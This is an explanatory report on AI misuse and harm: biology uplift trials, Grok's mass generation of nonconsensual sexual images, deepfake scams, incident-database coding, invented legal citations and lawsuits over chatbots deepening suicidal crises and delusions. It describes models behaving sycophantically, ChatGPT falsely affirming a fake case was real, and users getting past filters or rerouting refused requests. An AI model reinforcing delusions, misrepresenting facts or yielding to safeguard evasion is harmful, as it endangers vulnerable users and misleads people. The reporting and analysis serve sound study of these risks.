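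On three of the four question sets with expert scores, beginners with models also outscored experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

A ratio of four doesn't measure how accurate the beginners became. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts average accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, a little below the published estimate but well within its interval. If these figures are right, beginners with models still got most of the problems wrong. The evidence is also weaker than the total of 57 participants suggests, because only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. The other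 47 worked on the programming tasks, usually one each.

### Why the two results can both hold

The Active Site results are hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain in laboratory success, though one might expect a fourfold gain in knowledge to produce one. If a project needs both a correct plan and laboratory skill, and a model makes a correct plan four times as likely without changing the user's skill, the project becomes four times as likely to succeed. Something must therefore have reduced the gain.

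One likely reason is that participants without a model had time to catch up. Participants in the Active Site trial could spend 156 hours in the laboratory, search the web as often as they liked and try again after each failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people with the internet and 40% of people with a model know what to do after one hour, and that 70% and 80% do after eight weeks. The model's advantage would fall from a factor of four to about 1.14. In the real trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

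A beginner can also copy a model's answer into a test without understanding it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them, so the beginners sometimes made the answers worse. Laboratory work requires more than copying, because the user has to recognise that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and then carry out the advice. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

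An AI system acting on its own would need an automated laboratory, or people it had hired or deceived, to do the bench work. A person who misuses AI is closer to causing a biological catastrophe in this respect, but only if that person can do the bench work.

### Bad advice from older models

The models in the Active Site trial are now well over a year old. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so the results of similar trials will usually cover models that customers have already stopped using.

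Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found signs that the models' age mattered. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November, researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task in which people had to choose materials and a method at a computer before starting lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people in the model group who requested the right materials had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so poor lab technique had seemed to be the main problem. In their last attempts, however, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded,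 so the success rate among those using the right materials and method may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

The researchers also found that the mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The reanalysis of this task covered only the group with models, and estimating uplift would require knowing how often the internet group made the same choices and why.

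Model makers cannot settle whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology by running more written tests. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions before the trial began, yet models of that generation did not help more beginners complete the core tasks. But *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models had improved most on the difficult problems that researchers think are most relevant to real dangers. Because of this improvement and the corrected mistakes, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

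After seeing the results, the panel of forecasters that Parry and colleagues surveyed did not expect a dramatic change if Active Site repeated the trial. They predicted that 7% of beginners with models would finish in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. They made those predictions without the evidence from the notebooks, and might now give higher ones.

### More recent trials

No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. The new trials since May have tested written plans, not the hands-on laboratory work at which most participants in the Active Site trial failed.

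Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with some scientific education, but no degree in the field, to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. One group planned with an AI model from the start, another had only public tools such as a search engine, and a third planned without the model and then revised its plans with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

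The study confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological weapons. In the other fields, including biology, some of the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, but the plans did not improve enough to meet the study's test for a material benefit. An excellent answer can add little if a search engine leads to something nearly as useful. An earlier RAND study also found no significant effect on biological attack plans, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

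Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small study that tested whether beginners planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus got more help from the company's new Beam model than from Kimi K3, a rival model. The study therefore measured how much Beam would add to the risk from existing models, not how much AI adds to a web search. Reflection says the results were not statistically significant and that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

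Britain's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. It found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory, which is better evidence than grading the plans on paper. It also reported that beginners with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That does not by itself show that the model helped, because more than half of the internet-only group in the Active Site trial succeeded at one task that experts had expected to be difficult.

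### Beginners or trained people?

Some researchers think these trials have studied the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers. Prior experience made no clear difference to the effect of the models in the Active Site trial, but all the participants were close to being beginners.

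A small benefit to trained people could also be more dangerous than a larger benefit to beginners. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 beginners and 10 biologists want to cause an outbreak, and that without AI each beginner has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding and each biologist a one in 100 chance. The expected number of outbreaks is then 0.01 from the beginners and 0.1 from the biologists. Making the beginners four times as likely to succeed would add 0.03, while making the biologists only one and a half times as likely to succeed would add 0.05. With 10,000 beginners, the help to beginners would add more, and nobody has a good estimate of the size of either group.

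The best recent evidence about trained people comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in the field, were each paired with an expert in using AI models. The teams worked on a plant disease problem that served as a harmless substitute for weapons research. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams finished in 16 hours work that independent experts estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

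Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but if all six teams had been equally likely to win, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is more impressive, but it depends on the graders' estimate, and nobody had to make the plan work in a laboratory.

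Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons, though it said it could not be certain. It judged that the model could probably speed up the work of a well-funded expert team, but could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

A laboratory trial could measure that effect directly, but METR's author expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The author wants researchers to start testing designs now.

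Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that a complete beginner can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks or months, whereas expert judgment takes years, and that the simplest route to biological harm requires only the basic skills. High school students and amateurs learn many of these skills every year. The Active Site trial gives this view mixed support. Beginners did surprisingly well at one task, but after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, more than 90% had not finished the core sequence.

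If Jia and colleagues are right, beginners are more dangerous than many people assume, but less of that danger is due to AI, because a determined person can learn the skills from a course or a video. AI would then matter more for the planning and judgment that courses do not teach.

### The biological cases in Anthropic's September report

Trials measure what people can do with a model, but not whether anyone is trying to use one to cause harm. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support either medicine or biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological materials. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, so the cases may not be misuse.

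The users in all five cases were working scientists, not beginners, and some were on state-supported programmes. They had got round Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude, and they wanted help with grant applications, study design, data analysis and redesigning molecules. In one case Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, filters kept a researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for weeks of work, and the company estimates that its weaker models provided mostly clerical help. The filters may plausibly have reduced harm without stopping the researcher, although Anthropic was judging its own product. In the other case, requests that Claude refused went to another company's more permissive model, so Anthropic's refusals may have done little to slow the work.

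The filters hardly interfered with two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to stop beginners from making known weapons. The same research might lead to a painkiller or a poison, and a filter that checks one request at a time often cannot distinguish between them. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers hostile and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

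Anthropic does not regard these cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. It concludes that developers should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users and keep enough data to notice misuse. Because some of these researchers worked at credible institutions, developers would have to check that a user is a real scientist and also judge what the institution wants the research for.

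## Scams, fake sexual images and what incident counts show

The biology trials try to measure a danger in advance, but fake sexual images and impersonation fraud are already common and make up much of the public record of AI incidents. Incident counts are a limited guide to whether misuse or autonomous AI is the nearer danger, because they depend heavily on who collects the cases and how they classify them.

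### Grok and the images of January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the AI assistant Grok, and a sister company runs the social network X. The fullest official account of how people used Grok to digitally undress strangers in photos is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canadian privacy law.

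From spring 2025, users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photo, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. In July xAI introduced a model that kept faces closer to the original. Just before Christmas it added an editing button to images on X, including images other people had posted. X and xAI say they learned on December 28 that people were making sexual images without consent. That day Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two young girls.

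Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that requests surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

On January 8, xAI limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. It says that it also stopped that account from making sexualised fakes of identifiable people, and that it extended this block to Grok's app and website on January 14. But Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. They did not say whether that content showed real people, so xAI's claim and their report may both be true. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people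 when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### How many images there were

Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to pick out images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate instead took a random sample of 20,000 images, judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics also analysed Grok's images in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

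| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

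Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and 81% of 53% is 43%, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. Sampling error matters much less, because with 20,000 random images the 65% should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

The estimate for children is less precise. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image of a child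 meets the legal definition of abuse material.

None of the three analyses could measure consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would probably have qualified. But all three covered only images that Grok posted publicly, and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its app or on its website.

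Even the lowest estimate is far above anything researchers had recorded on a single site. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues had judged that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. With Grok, users did not even have to find, install or adapt a model, and it also published the images for them.

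The episode also shows that a developer can restrict a model's output after release if it runs the model itself. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from over half to nearly 10% by mid-January, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. No developer could have done that with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. But xAI took 11 days to introduce the main restrictions, and Grok posted all 4.4 million images after the date when the companies say they knew about the problem. Removal was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on January 15.

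### Who was responsible

In June 2026 the Canadian commissioner found that the companies had broken Canadian privacy law by making sexualised fakes without valid consent. The companies had told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round their safeguards and that users bore primary responsibility for what they generated. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Before the surge, xAI had rated the occasional generation of such images as a low risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might ask for them.

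Both sides are partly right. The case is misuse because the harmful aim came from the users, but xAI decided how easy the misuse would be and how many people would see the results.

The companies rejected the commissioner's findings and refused to suspend the image tool, though they agreed to annual outside audits. X said violations had fallen by about half, but the commissioner could not tell what number had been halved and treated the complaint as unresolved.

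Other regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) lists no provisional finding so far. A fine could reach 10% of worldwide revenue. British law does not let Ofcom investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under EU law without assessing Grok in any of them.

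In January, 35 US state attorneys general wrote to xAI about deepfakes (National Law Review, 2026, *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI*). Virginia and Oregon brought the first state lawsuits on November 23. They allege that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, misled people about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy mode" without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*).

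xAI has also gone to court. In July it sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. In that case xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children, according to InternetUA's *xAI вперше подала до суду на користувача Grok* (2026). Those numbers suggest that xAI has acted against many users, but they do not show how many others it missed.

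Rules for large platforms do not reach most fake sexual images of politicians, which tend to be on small, often offshore sites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 46 women members, about one in six, are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. However, they found live manipulated images of only eight, or about one in 35 women members. Others appeared on pages that placed a link to an image-making tool beside their biography, or in search results for material that may have disappeared or never existed. Such pages can also harm a politician, but not in the same way as a published fake.

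### Impersonation for money and for politics

Impersonation works because people treat a familiar voice or face as proof of who is speaking. Software can now imitate both from recordings, which weakens that proof. In one case from March 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated voice to pose as a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam. In another, a fake video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly helped criminals take nearly $1 million from an older person in Ontario through a cryptocurrency scheme. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both cases among recent additions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

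A criminal who clones a voice has to research each victim, because a copy of a daughter's voice is useful against her family and hardly anyone else. A fake endorsement from a prime minister, by contrast, costs about the same to make whether a hundred people see it or a million, so it can make money even if nearly everyone ignores it.

Criminals can also share the tools. Scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds reportedly used the same platform, which is said to run on AI. A scam operation in Myanmar reportedly used another such platform and still forced a trafficked worker to take part, so AI has not removed the need for human labour.

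The same networks would presumably have stolen something without AI, so the $75 million does not measure what AI added. National fraud totals are an even poorer measure, because they combine frauds that involved AI with frauds that did not. Asking victims would not fully separate the two, since they often cannot tell whether a voice on the phone was synthetic. For this reason, many titles in the AI Incident Database describe the voice or video as "purported" AI.

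In influence operations, people use false identities or fabricated material to sway public opinion. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy, and a group known as Storm-1516 reportedly spread invented stories about a data centre in Armenia. The damage is harder to establish than in fraud, where victims lose money, because a false video may reach many voters without changing anyone's mind.

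### What 148 new entries count

Atherton, who edits the roundups, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten groups.

| Group | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political and other influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
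| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns against reading the groups as a measure of how often each harm occurs, so the counts can't establish that scams are more than twice as serious a problem as agents and cyberattacks combined. In the influence operations group, for example, 14 of the 25 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Without those 14, the group would have 11 entries, the same as agents and cybersecurity.

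The research on Kosovo improved the database by adding incidents that news outlets abroad had largely ignored. It also suggests that the database may be missing many similar cases from other countries where nobody has searched the local press. A case is most likely to enter the database if a victim complains, a journalist writes about it and an editor finds the article.

The entries also don't all come from the same period. The database dates one of the new fraud cases to 2020, while several late-July episodes involving agents came too late for this batch. A rise from one batch to the next could mean more harm, more reporting or an editor catching up on old cases.

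Each entry also counts once, whatever its size. One entry covers scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee, and another covers the networks with $75 million in proceeds. If an editor recorded Grok's January images as a single incident, up to 3 million images would add only one to the total. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which analyses the same database, helps by letting users filter incidents by the severity of the harm, but an AI model assigns the ratings from reports that vary widely in detail.

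The count of Grok's images is much better evidence of frequency than the database. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled images Grok had posted, so it could estimate what share were sexualised. Nobody has a list of all harmful uses of AI to sample from, so the database's 27 scams and 11 agent or cybersecurity cases are not estimates of how often either happens.

Even a complete record of past incidents would leave out any kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet. A list of nuclear accidents drawn up in March 1986 would not have included Chernobyl, which exploded the following month. This applies equally to a pandemic that someone starts with an AI model's help and to an AI system that escapes human control.

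### How coding decides the answer

The AI Incident Database also publishes an automatic classification of 988 incidents under categories developed for the MIT repository. The figures seem to support opposite conclusions about whether AI systems are more dangerous than their users. The classification lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents (71%) and humans as the main cause of 281 (28%), but the largest of its seven risk categories is "Malicious actors & misuse", with 283 incidents.

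Both results follow from the definitions. The scheme attributes a harm to AI when it comes from the system's own decisions or actions, such as "generating harmful content", and to humans when they use a system improperly. Grok's images fit both definitions, because people asked for them and the model made them.

This overlap is probably common, judging by the published totals. The classifier labelled 416 incidents as intentional, meaning that the harm was the expected result of pursuing a goal. Even if all 281 incidents with a human cause were intentional, 135 intentional incidents would remain, and at most eight of those could belong to the category for other or unclear causes. The classifier therefore named AI as the cause of an intentional harm in at least 127 incidents. In some of these, a system may have harmed people on its own, but it seems much more likely that a person asked a model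 for a fake video. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that making deepfake videos is the most common primary purpose of the AI systems in the database.

Sexual images can also fit more than one risk category. The scheme lists "humiliating or sexual imagery" under fraud and targeted manipulation, which is part of misuse. It lists child sexual abuse material and pornography under exposure to toxic content, which it groups with discrimination. The total for misuse is therefore lower if a classifier puts Grok's images under toxic content.

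Different classifiers can also produce different totals. Intentional harm accounts for 42% of incidents in the AI Incident Database's figures and about half in the repository's own analysis. The two use separate automatic classifiers and may cover different sets of incidents. According to the repository, its classifier agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the patterns should still be treated as indicative.

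Very few of the 699 incidents attributed to AI are evidence of risk from autonomous systems. The classification scheme has a category for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, within a broader group of 261 safety problems and failures. The classifier put 253 of these under lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that performed badly. That leaves at most eight incidents, about 1% of the 699, in which an AI system might have pursued a goal of its own.

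That low number is not very reassuring, because the same database also records very few cases of AI-assisted hacking, which is known to be common. Fraud and influence operations account for 277 of the 283 misuse incidents, leaving at most six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Yet Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic alone had banned for malicious hacking in about a year. Hacking is less likely than fraud to be reported publicly, because a fraud victim can tell a reporter what happened, while often only the developer can see that a hacker used its model.

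## Careless and vulnerable users

In many entries in the AI Incident Database, nobody meant to hurt anyone. For example, a lawyer files an AI's answer without checking it, a person in despair confides in a chatbot, or a researcher gives an agent full access to her inbox. It is fair to call the lawyer careless, but not the person in despair, who may be in no state to judge the chatbot's replies. The researcher's case is harder to classify.

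### Lawyers who filed invented cases

A language model can produce a legal citation that looks right but refers to a case that never existed. The best-known example comes from Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit in a New York federal court. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it produced several fake court decisions, complete with quotations.

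Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the reply was yes. He didn't look the decisions up in a legal database. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, the judge demanded copies, and Mata's lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. OpenAI paid nothing, and the judge dismissed Mata's claim as too late.

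The publicity did not stop other lawyers from doing the same. Atherton's roundup of new entries from May to July 2026 includes four more US cases in which lawyers reportedly received sanctions over such citations. In one, Withers v. City of Aberdeen, four lawyers were sanctioned. Similar errors have also come from large firms and from software made for lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors, and Westlaw CoCounsel reportedly made up quotations in another case.

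Small fines may not be enough to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes an hour worth $300, and that one unchecked brief in 100 (an invented rate) leads to a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is then $50 a brief, so a lawyer who cares only about money would skip the check. Embarrassment and the threat of losing a licence probably deter lawyers more than the fine does.

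It is still fairly clear who should fix the problem, because a lawyer who signs a filing can look up a case in minutes, and the other side has a strong incentive to do the same. These checks fail if the judge makes the mistake. India's National Company Law Tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in one of its decisions, and the losing party could suffer from an error that neither side made.

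### The suits over self-harm and delusion

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for homework, gave him harmful information when he talked about suicide and often failed to direct him to help. They also say OpenAI chose not to block such conversations, although it blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

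Fortune (2025) reported that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. These counts are less informative than they look, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. It is more useful to the family that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. If that is right, the company's software detected the danger many times, and the dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next.

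OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted the chats selectively.

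OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use and getting past its filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. That is misuse only in a contractual sense, since he wasn't trying to harm anyone else. In making this argument, OpenAI also concedes that a 16-year-old could get past the filters.

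No court appears to have ruled on what caused Raine's death or any of the others. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such suits to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August the judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead the litigation.

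States are suing on different grounds. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the suit as the first by any US state. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits.

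The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and led some users to harm themselves or others. The states prepared their complaints with the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them, so the suits are not eight independent investigations.

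The Raines have to link ChatGPT to one death, while the states rely mostly on consumer protection law and mainly have to show that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety. The states could win without proving that a conversation caused anyone's death, and a win would be little evidence of how often ChatGPT makes a crisis worse. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

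OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the states' examples may all predate it, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But the campaign group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported a similar failure in the alerts meant for parents.

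These cases may end without a finding of fact, because OpenAI could settle. Meta did so in August, ending a trial by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young people on its social networks.

### How agreement can deepen a delusion

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) notes that a sycophantic assistant, which tends to tell users what they want to hear, may accept a belief that a friend, relative or doctor would question. In a long conversation, the assistant also responds to all the earlier text, including its own agreement, so the user's story can come to dominate the exchange.

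Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. He describes a noise to a chatbot, which agrees that it sounds suspicious. If he thinks that answer is twice as likely when the neighbours are spying as when they are not, his odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. He is 78% sure after five such answers and 99% sure after ten. His arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong to treat the answers as evidence, because the chatbot would have agreed with him either way.

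Careful users may also be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational user could become dangerously confident of something false. This could still happen when the chatbot could not invent facts, and also when the user knew it might be sycophantic. A chatbot that says only true things can still mislead by selecting the ones that fit the user's theory, so warning labels and better fact-checking may not be enough. Because this was a simulation, it cannot show how many real people are affected.

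*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides some evidence from real chats that users submitted. It reports that conversations were twice as long when chatbots used certain tactics. Many of the users came to believe that the chatbot was sentient and formed a strong bond with it. But someone already deep in a delusion may both prompt these tactics and keep writing for longer, so the correlation does not show that the tactics prolonged the conversations. People who submit their chats to researchers are also unlikely to be typical users.

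When a user is mentally ill, it is even harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed to the harm. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His illness could have produced the delusions without a chatbot, but it could also have made him unusually vulnerable to an agreeable one. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to expect that some of them will be ill.

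Most of this research is about false beliefs. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* argues that accounts of sycophancy focus too much on them. This matters for suicide, because an assistant that echoes a person's despair may do harm even if the person believes nothing that a fact-checker could correct.

### Newer models in simulated crises

Transluce, an AI evaluation group, has produced the strongest evidence that design makes a difference. In August 2026 it published tests of 77 versions of models from several companies, based on more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. Some users had suicidal thoughts, and others had symptoms of psychosis or mania. Other AI models graded the conversations against standards that Transluce developed with more than 30 clinical experts.

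GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. They almost never endorsed suicide and were better at connecting users with human help. They did worse when a user presented the matter as a practical or creative task, and sometimes continued a story even though its details suggested it was about the user's own death.

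Developers have evidently found ways to make their models less agreeable with people in crisis, and some have gone much further than others. The results don't measure harm to real people, because Transluce chose many of its simulated users to be difficult. It also had to test the older models through the interface for software developers, without the extra safeguards that a chatbot app may have had when people were using it.

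In 2025, McBain and colleagues at RAND put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots. The chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions but were inconsistent on others that were slightly more indirect (Fortune, 2025). Because the questions were asked separately, the test could not show whether safeguards weaken over weeks of conversation. OpenAI has since built tests from long conversations that it selected as likely to go wrong, and reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable on them.

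### What 0.15% of users means

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. Four months later, in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the shares had not changed,

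0.15% × 900 million = 1.35 million people a week

showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

Even simple safeguards are difficult at this scale. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.35 million people would take trained employees 112,500 hours a week, the work of about 2,800 full-time staff. OpenAI's actual team is tiny and cannot keep up with the disturbing material, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

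The 1.35 million is also a count of flagged users, not of people who are really planning suicide. OpenAI notes that any system sensitive enough to find rare conversations will flag some by mistake. For example, if 900,000 users a week (0.1%) were truly at risk, and the system found 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.06% of everyone else, it would flag 810,000 people correctly and about 540,000 wrongly, for the same total of 1.35 million. Four in ten flags would be false, and the system would miss 90,000 people at risk.

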